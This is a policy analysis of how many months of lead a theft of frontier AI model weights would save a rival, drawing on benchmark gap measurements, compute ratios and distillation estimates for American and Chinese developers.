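# How much lead time the theft of a frontier AI model would erase

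## What it means for a theft to erase a lead

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. A small number of companies build such models, and analysts usually measure the gap between them, or between the United States and China, in months. A lead ordinarily shrinks as rivals read published research, hire each other's staff and learn from finished products what is possible. Theft could also shrink it, because a trained model is a computer file, and a rival company or state that stole the file would have something that took the leader a great deal of time and money to make. The thief would not gain all of that time, because it would first have to get the copy working while the leader kept improving its own models.

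### What a copied file contains

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The largest models have trillions of them. Training adjusts these numbers against huge quantities of text and other data until the model performs well. The developer can then copy the weights like any other data, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the largest models in the range of terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice but does not rule one out.

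The file is valuable because of what went into making it. The most visible part is compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train, run and experiment with models. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, RAND gave an estimate of thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year) and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are from 2024 and the models are now old, but the large gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using it is why anyone would steal weights.

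According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and compute to run the model. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, many employees have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

In April 2026, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley sent nine AI companies a letter that compared stolen weights to a finished product rather than a blueprint. The letter appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), a release from Banks's office. A thief who has the weights can use the model but may still be unable to build the next one. The weights do not include the training data, the training code, the record of failed experiments, the chips,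 or the people who know why the developer made its choices. The thief can study the model and train it further for its own purposes, but would have to reconstruct most of the method.

Theft of weights also differs from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. A distiller uses the model's answers, not its weights, and has to train its imitation on its own chips. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relayed claims that two Chinese companies had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model to train their latest releases. The claims rest largely on anonymous sources, and no one has published the logs that would settle them.

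### What "months ahead" means

A fast follower is a developer that reaches each capability some months after the leader, partly by learning from the leader. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two measures of the follower's distance from the leader. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability.

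Most published figures look backward, measuring how long ago American models performed about as well as the best Chinese models do now. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts this gap at six and a half months. The research group Epoch AI calculates such gaps from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last time the leading American model scored the same or lower, counting a difference of up to one point as a tie. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it on this index until May 2024, so the gap had reached 14 months just before then.

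In that case, the forward-looking gap in March 2023 was also 14 months, but nobody could have known that until the follower caught up. A forward-looking gap has to be forecast, because it can be measured only in hindsight, as a backward-looking gap.

If the leader and follower improve at the same pace, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal. If the leader is faster, the forward-looking gap is longer. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on some index, the follower gains 10, and 5 points separate them. The leader covered those 5 points in the last four months, while the follower will need six. Real estimates can differ by more than this. For Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a gap of four to five months looking backward and roughly nine to eleven looking forward. The longer estimate, though, starts from the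 April launch of the American model that Chinese developers have to match. The lead erased by a theft has to be counted from the day of the theft, when part of that wait may already be over.

Launch dates add another distortion. The April model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to it, possibly in a somewhat different version, from 24 February, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Outsiders who date capabilities by launch will miss those weeks, but a spy inside the company would not have to wait for the launch.

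### The months a thief saves

What a theft is worth depends on what would have happened otherwise. The baseline is the catch-up time without theft: the forward-looking gap, counted from the day of the theft, if no theft takes place. Against it stands the absorption time, which runs from taking the weights to using the model at useful scale. The months saved are the difference:

> months saved = catch-up time without theft − absorption time

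The remaining lead is how far ahead the leader still is when the thief has the stolen model working.

Suppose a follower would need 7 months to match the leader's newest model on its own, and both sides improve at the same steady pace. The follower steals the weights on the day the leader finishes training and needs 2 months to absorb them, so the theft saves it 5 months. By then the leader has had 2 more months to work, and the follower is running a model that the leader had 2 months ago, so the remaining lead is 2 months. In this simple case, the remaining lead always equals the absorption time.

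If absorption takes 6 months, the theft saves only one month, and the leader is still 6 months ahead. Absorption might take that long because the follower is short of chips or because the software to run such a large model is hard to write. If it took 8 months, the theft would save nothing, because the follower's own model would be ready first.

The lead left after a theft also depends on whether the leader is already training a better model. Suppose the leader finished the stolen model 3 months before the theft and finishes its successor 1 month after. The follower would have needed 7 months to match the stolen model on its own but gets its copy working in 2, so the theft still saves it 5 months. By the time the copy works, though, the leader has the successor, and the follower has a model the leader finished 5 months earlier. If the successor were delayed beyond that point, both sides would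 be using the same model, and outsiders would see no gap until the successor was finished.

| Case | Catch-up time without theft | Absorption time | Months saved | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model stolen, quick absorption | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| New model stolen, slow absorption | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Stolen model 3 months old, successor nearly ready | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| New model stolen, instant absorption | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

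Both terms of the subtraction are hard to determine. "Useful scale" could mean a few researchers querying the model or a whole industry working with it, which would take far more chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that American AI computing power is roughly 16 times China's, and scaling01 points out that older chips would limit both how many copies a country could run and how fast they would work. Two analysts could agree on every technical fact of a theft and still estimate absorption times months apart because they assume different scales of use.

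The baseline is just as hard to pin down, because distillation already shortens the time a follower needs to catch up without stealing weights. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has said early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data that distillers harvested from its models by around 90 to 99 per cent. If such defences hold, followers will take longer on their own, and stealing weights would save them more time than it does now. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce the time a theft saves, because a thief gains only what the stolen model offers beyond the best open one. By Epoch AI's count, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026.

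### How long the closure lasts, and whether it happens again

People who say that a theft would erase a lead often conflate three claims: that the thief saves many months, that the lead stays erased, and that the thief can keep doing it. The formula gives only the time the thief saves.

How long the lead stays smaller depends on how much the stolen model helps the thief's own work. In the example, the lead drops from 7 months to 2 when the copy starts working, 2 months after the theft. If the stolen model doesn't help the thief build anything else, the lead then grows by a month every month. It is back to 7 months by 7 months after the theft, when the thief's own programme produces an equally good model, so the theft has shortened the lead for only five months. At the other extreme, the stolen model moves the thief's whole programme forward by 5 months, and the lead stays at 2 months for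 as long as the two sides keep the same pace.

A real theft would presumably fall somewhere between the two. A capable model can help with research, which would make the thief's gain more lasting. scaling01 gives the example of writing the low-level code that makes experiments run efficiently on chips. But the leader has the same tool or a better one, and usually more compute to use it with, so the gap may widen again, at a rate that researchers try to estimate with growth models.

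Whether the thief can steal repeatedly matters at least as much. A single theft yields one file, while a lasting compromise of a developer's networks or staff yields new models and methods as they appear. If the thief in the example took the leader's newest model every 3 months and absorbed each in 2, its gap would swing between 2 and 5 months and never return to 7, even if it learned nothing from the files. It would probably learn a good deal, because lasting access would also let it copy code and read internal discussions, which should shorten the absorption time as well.

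Former officials expect an effort of this broader kind. In July 2026 they told the House Intelligence Committee that China would use a range of intelligence-gathering techniques against American AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Their testimony covers intentions and methods, and does not establish that any intelligence service has lasting access to a frontier developer today.

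### Why the question is live

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Reuters saw the letters, and Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her story, that Khanna warned China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click if it stole the weights of an advanced model. He also warned that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. He asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper noted that the companies have reported many cases of distillation but that few thefts of weights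 are known.

Taken literally, a single click corresponds to the last row of the table, where absorption takes no time and no lead remains. The warning would still matter if a theft erased only part of the lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as putting the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China", and a saving of 5 months would be most of such a lead. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reports that Khanna told a hearing in December that the next two years would be the defining moment of the race, and five months is about a fifth of that period.

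RAND's researchers set out five levels of security for model weights, and in December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* repeated the report but noted that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said this was well below what they would need against a state like China. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that she also warned that stronger security measures, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, could slow the development of new models. A leading company may therefore have to give up part of its lead to protect the rest from theft.

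Too few thefts of frontier weights are known for anyone to measure how much time a theft saves, so the evidence is indirect. Benchmark gaps and compute-based models help estimate how long catching up would take without theft, and the use of openly released weights gives some indication of how well a thief could use a stolen model. Scenario forecasts estimate the overall effect of a theft, and growth models deal with what happens afterwards. Espionage cases at technology firms show what thieves took and how long they had access. The longest record is of copied nuclear weapons, aircraft, missiles and industrial products, where historians and economists can compare what the copier gained with what it would probably have managed alone.

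## Benchmark measurements of how far followers trail

A theft cannot save a follower more time than it would have needed to catch up on its own, so the size of the gap limits how much stolen weights can help. Benchmark scores give the most direct measurements of that gap, but in 2026 analysts' estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from about six weeks to about eight months. Most of the spread comes from which tests the analysts chose and how they converted scores into dates.

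### How analysts turn scores into dates

An analyst first has to reduce a model's results on many tests to one number. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, both do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the chance that a model solves a task as

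> p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit the successes and failures it observed. Epoch's ECI works on similar lines, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, it also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and it can score models that have not all taken the same tests.

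The analyst then has to find when the leader had the follower's score. The leader has rarely had exactly that score, because new models appear only every few weeks or months. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models on the ECI, GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. The gap is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 months from the stronger. Fitting smooth trend lines through both countries' best models gives 6.1 months.

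Epoch AI, using its one-point rule for ties, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. At the end of that period, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

Dates produced this way are quite sensitive to small changes in the scores. In the scores behind that study, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025 stood at 145.3 and o3 at 146.8, so the gap that day was seven and a half months. Epoch has since re-estimated its scores, and in a 2026 edition DeepSeek-V3.2, released that same day, has 146.5 and o3 has 147.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 is now within a point of both o3 and Grok 4, the American leader until GPT-5 arrived in August, so the same rule puts the gap on 1 December at less than four months.

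Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models uses a looser rule for a match. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading closed model was "not significantly better". To judge this, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, so an open model that is probably somewhat worse can count as a match. This rule produced the average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the 2026 average rose to six months.

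The six-month figure better matches the gap in points. Open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. OpenAI's models gained 14.3 points a year according to scaling01's fit, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch's two comparisons largely cover the same models. The open-weight group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so it cannot trail the frontier by more than the Chinese group does.

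### Public and private tests

CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly.

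On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. On the unpublished part of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, they were 46 and 79. Once two models both score close to full marks, a test cannot measure the gap between them.

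Developers also tune their models to public tests. Epoch suspects that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would explain why their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But followers are not the only ones who do it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter piece about a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says that tuning is standard at many laboratories and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. It treats the published scores as genuine but says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals. Tuning distorts the measured gap only to the extent that one side does more of it, and the private tests suggest that followers do.

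An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was independently evaluated several times after its release on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave separate results for overall and cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against using the results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Z.ai made its own claim about coding. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model does largely by itself.

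| Who measured GLM-5.2, and on what | American model it resembled | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 1 to 2 |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

All five results may accurately describe the same model. It was close to the frontier on the coding tests that its developer reported and further behind when it had to sustain a long attack. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has far fewer of them. CAISI found GLM-5.2 clearly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's claim.

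Estimates of the gap varied even more for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. scaling01 put the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to agentic and short coding tasks. That is a third or less of the gap on the ECI. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot published included no cyber tests and very little serious mathematics.

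In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes had models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so much weaker at cyber tasks than its general rankings imply.

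A general index therefore understates what someone would gain by stealing weights for cyber operations, while someone who wanted a good coding assistant might gain very little.

### Launch dates and models kept back

All these figures look backward from one public launch to another, so they leave out part of what a thief could save.

scaling01's forecasts allow a rough comparison for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model has no official ECI score, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161, with a plausible range of 158 to 166. If their trends hold, Moonshot will reach that level around 23 December 2026, while the trend for Chinese models as a whole gets there in March 2027. A thief who took the weights in mid-July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out, could have saved at most five to eight months. Taking them on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff already had access,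 would have raised the ceiling to ten to twelve months, provided that the February version was as good as the April one.

The forecasts are imprecise and assume that neither side changes pace. The 90 per cent range for the Chinese trend runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

Time between training and launch also affects comparisons between two launched models. If the leader keeps finished models for three months before launch and the follower keeps its own for one, launch dates understate the gap by two months. scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could add about a month, and suspects that in mid-2026 the leading companies were holding back their strongest models because the legal position on releasing models with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities was unclear. Outsiders cannot check the size of this hidden lead. Epoch names unreleased models as one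 reason its own figures may be too low.

### How the gap moved from 2023 to late 2026

The gap was widest at the start, when no Chinese model matched GPT-4 for 14 months, and it has never closed. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but still behind the leading American models.

The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April and GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in June. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI in July. AISI also found a narrowing gap in cyber skills, where open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

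Some of this movement only reflects the timing of releases. The gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops all at once. A measurement taken the week after a big Chinese launch will look much better for China than one taken the week after a big American launch.

Measurements from the autumn of 2026 conflict. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead over China at a record low of 3 per cent (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026), down from 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The October figure is based on LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, also expresses the American lead as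 a percentage.

Converting a percentage like this into months requires knowing how long the leader took to gain those last 2.3 points. That could be a long time near the top of a ranking, because even a much better model has little room to score higher. In September, only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

By late November, news reports described a widening gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The index had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, so this gap is not directly comparable with the narrow one in July. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and an estimate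 by Epoch that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

The nine-month figure in the headline is a projection. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach nine months if American companies' defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further, while the United States is also cutting off the rented chips that many of them used. No benchmark had shown a gap that large at the time. Epoch's measurement of six to seven months is the best recent baseline, and it is close to the average since 2023.

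Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. These descriptions are partly compatible, since a gap can shrink from eight months to five without being about to disappear. But "catching up" tends to suggest that the lead is nearly gone, in which case a theft would save almost no time, and the measurements do not support that.

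### Gaps between American developers

The leading American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. Epoch's 2026 scores and release dates show how often the company in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed.

| Model in first place | Developer | Released | ECI | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 12 weeks |
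| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5, including its Pro version | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 7 weeks |
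| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | at least 5 weeks |

The median stay at the top is between five and seven weeks, depending on when GPT-5.5 Pro lost its place. Many of the steps from one leader to the next are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from about 155 to 165, so some changes at the top may not reflect a real difference between the models.

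Companies that missed first place were close behind. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored within half a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then eight weeks old. Meta's Muse Spark came within a point of GPT-5.3-Codex nine weeks after that model's release. Google held first place in February until OpenAI passed it, and 12 weeks later, at the end of May, Google had still not improved on its February score.

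A rival two or three months behind has little to gain from stealing a launched model. If it needed two months to get the copy working, as in the earlier example, the theft would save it a month at most. On the same assumption, a state six or seven months behind would save four or five months, and more if it develops models more slowly than the leader. But the state would probably need longer than an American rival to get the copy working, since the rival has plenty of suitable chips and staff who have run models of similar size.

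Unreleased models can change this calculation. When Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, the best public model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. If scaling01's estimate is right and applies to the version staff used, Anthropic was about 4 points ahead of that model. At OpenAI's fitted pace, gaining 4 points takes three to four months, roughly twice the usual lag between these companies measured by launch dates.

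### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmarks don't measure absorption time or most of what would determine it. A score reflects the number of correct answers but not the size of the model or how many copies its owner can run. In AISI's price comparison, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers' prices are not the same as running costs, but a thief short of chips could find that a stolen model is better than its own and too expensive to use widely.

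Measured gaps also reflect any copying that has already happened, including any undiscovered theft, so benchmarks can only approximate how long followers would take to catch up without theft.

Safeguards make most public comparisons understate what a thief would gain. American companies put filters around their models to block dangerous requests, but these filters run outside the weights, so a thief would get the model without them. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off, so its cyber results better reflect the capabilities a thief would get than tests of the public versions do.

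A stolen model would get the same benchmark scores as the original, so the gap would appear to close on the day the copy started working, even if the thief were no closer to building a successor.

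## Estimates of how far behind followers would be on their own

Followers are six to seven months behind on benchmarks while already borrowing a great deal from the leaders without stealing weights. Some of this borrowing could stop, so the months a theft would save depend on how much time the borrowing saves them.

### From chips to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has used compute to estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be on their own. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, set out the steps in December 2026. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments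 with its R1 model to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the measured gap.

According to 80,000 Hours, closing half the gap in this way is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures are consistent if every doubling of compute saves the same amount of time. A sixteenfold difference is four doublings, so each saves 3.25 months, and a fourfold increase saves 6.5 months, or half the gap.

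The same reasoning gives a general formula. It is a reconstruction from the published figures, and IFP may have reached them by another route. Suppose both sides use equally good methods and improve at the same pace, and call a developer's chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods its effective compute. Then

> lead in months = 12 × log(R ÷ d) ÷ log(g)

where R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, d is the factor by which distillation stretches the follower's compute, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. With R at 16 and no distillation (d = 1), the lead comes to 13 months only if g is about 13.

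That growth rate is open to doubt. According to a 2026 IFP policy report, training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. If the number of chips in use also tripled every year, effective compute would grow thirtyfold a year, and a 16-fold advantage would be worth less than ten months.

Other figures in the policy report suggest instead that 13 months is too low. The report estimates that the American compute advantage is about tenfold and the lead about eight months, and that countering distillation could add about seven more. If a tenfold advantage is worth the combined 15 months, effective compute grows only about sixfold a year, and at that pace a 16-fold advantage would be worth 18 months. So the 13-month estimate could easily be off by several months in either direction, even if the chip count is right.

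A fixed ratio also implies a fixed lead, but the gap Epoch AI measured varied from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and late 2025, so the formula can at best describe an average.

### Counting the chips

The ratio of 16 is one of several in circulation. The Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, as Just Security, an online journal of national security law, reports. That is a ratio of about five. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses a ratio of five. If the formula's growth rate stays at 13, the lead varies with the ratio like this:

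| American advantage in compute | What the ratio counts | Lead on compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | All high-end AI compute in each country | 7.5 months | 1 month |
| 10 times | Compute each country can use, in IFP's policy report | 11 months | 4 months |
| 16 times | Compute of the leading developers, rented chips included | 13 months | 6.5 months |
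| 50 times | Production of AI computing power | 18 months | 12 months |

The ratio of five is probably not the right one to use, because a country's chips are spread over many companies and uses. If it were right, compute alone would account for the whole measured gap and distillation would be worth almost nothing. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent, which puts the ratio between single companies somewhere from 5 to 15. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

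Building a frontier model depends on how much compute a single project has. The AI Futures Project points out that China could therefore catch up, or even take the lead, by concentrating its chips better than the United States does. A government determined enough to steal weights might also be willing to concentrate its chips, which would shorten the time it needs to catch up without theft.

The ratio is much higher when measured by production than by use because most of China's compute doesn't come from Chinese factories. IFP's policy report says four other sources reduce an advantage of 50 to 100 times in production to about ten times in use: approved sales of American chips, smuggling, foreign foundries that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services abroad. IFP attributes the tenfold figure to work it had not yet published. Smuggling and the use of foreign cloud services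 are hard for outsiders to count. 80,000 Hours adds that Chinese firms bought more than a million NVIDIA gaming and design cards in 2026 to use for AI.

### What the R1 experiments showed

There is little evidence for distillation's share of the estimate. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller open-weight models called Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI compares the results by model size. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one piece of text. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

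| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model with a fifth of R1's active parameters scores within five points of R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA. Epoch AI calculated that matching the distilled model through ordinary training on text would take several times as much training judged by GPQA, and several hundred times as much or more judged by MATH. An estimate calibrated on these experiments depends heavily on the choice of test.

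Epoch AI found a little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Other parts of its training also helped, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that tokens and parameters are not the same as compute, but guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If "several" means between three and six, the formula gives five to eight months, which is compatible with IFP's 6.5.

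Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough for the R1 experiments, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the student model has to be reasonably large to learn what the teacher can do, so a shortage of chips limits what a follower can gain. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI expects that followers will still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

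### What borrowing is worth in months

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reached a conclusion similar to IFP's. He estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times, which put the gap at three to six months.

| Estimate | Lead with distillation | Lead without it | What distillation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, from the 16-fold ratio | 6.5 months | 13 months | 6.5 months |
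| IFP, policy report | 8 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| Khan | 3 to 6 months | almost 6 to 12 months | almost 3 to 6 months |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. IFP's policy report takes its seven-month figure from an unnamed "US industry estimate", and American companies have a commercial interest in a high figure. Anthropic claims that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Khan's estimate is qualified with "could". None of these figures comes from observing a developer that lost access to the outputs of American models.

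*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that outputs from frontier models are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, though it accepts that they give a follower a cheap and effective start on reasoning, especially early in training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a position in between. It says that distillation can definitely help a developer catch up much faster, but that most of it is routine work, such as cleaning data, that many models could handle. It calls the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic reported "very mixed".

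ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the closest thing to a test. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This supports the view that distillation matters, but it is one executive's account, and nobody has said how many months ByteDance lost.

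ChinaTalk thinks the true value of borrowing is somewhat above 6.5 months because distillation is only one way to benefit from being second. It prefers the term "drafting", from cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. Followers can often buy the same products much more cheaply some months later, when sellers offer them more widely. They also read blog posts about promising techniques and pick up ideas by socializing in San Francisco. ChinaTalk counts stolen secrets and weights as drafting too, so its figure does not isolate what followers gain without theft.

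These additions are hard to fit with IFP's arithmetic. ChinaTalk starts from a measured gap of seven months and adds two for the time American companies keep their best models to themselves. If borrowing is worth at least another 6.5 months, followers on their own would be at least 15 months behind, but IFP attributes only 13 months to compute. Either IFP converts chips into too few months, or American companies have some further advantage, such as better staff.

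### How fast ideas travel

Epoch AI's essay examines whether developers with little compute can make up for it with ideas. An idea narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A tenfold gap is unchanged if both use the same trick.

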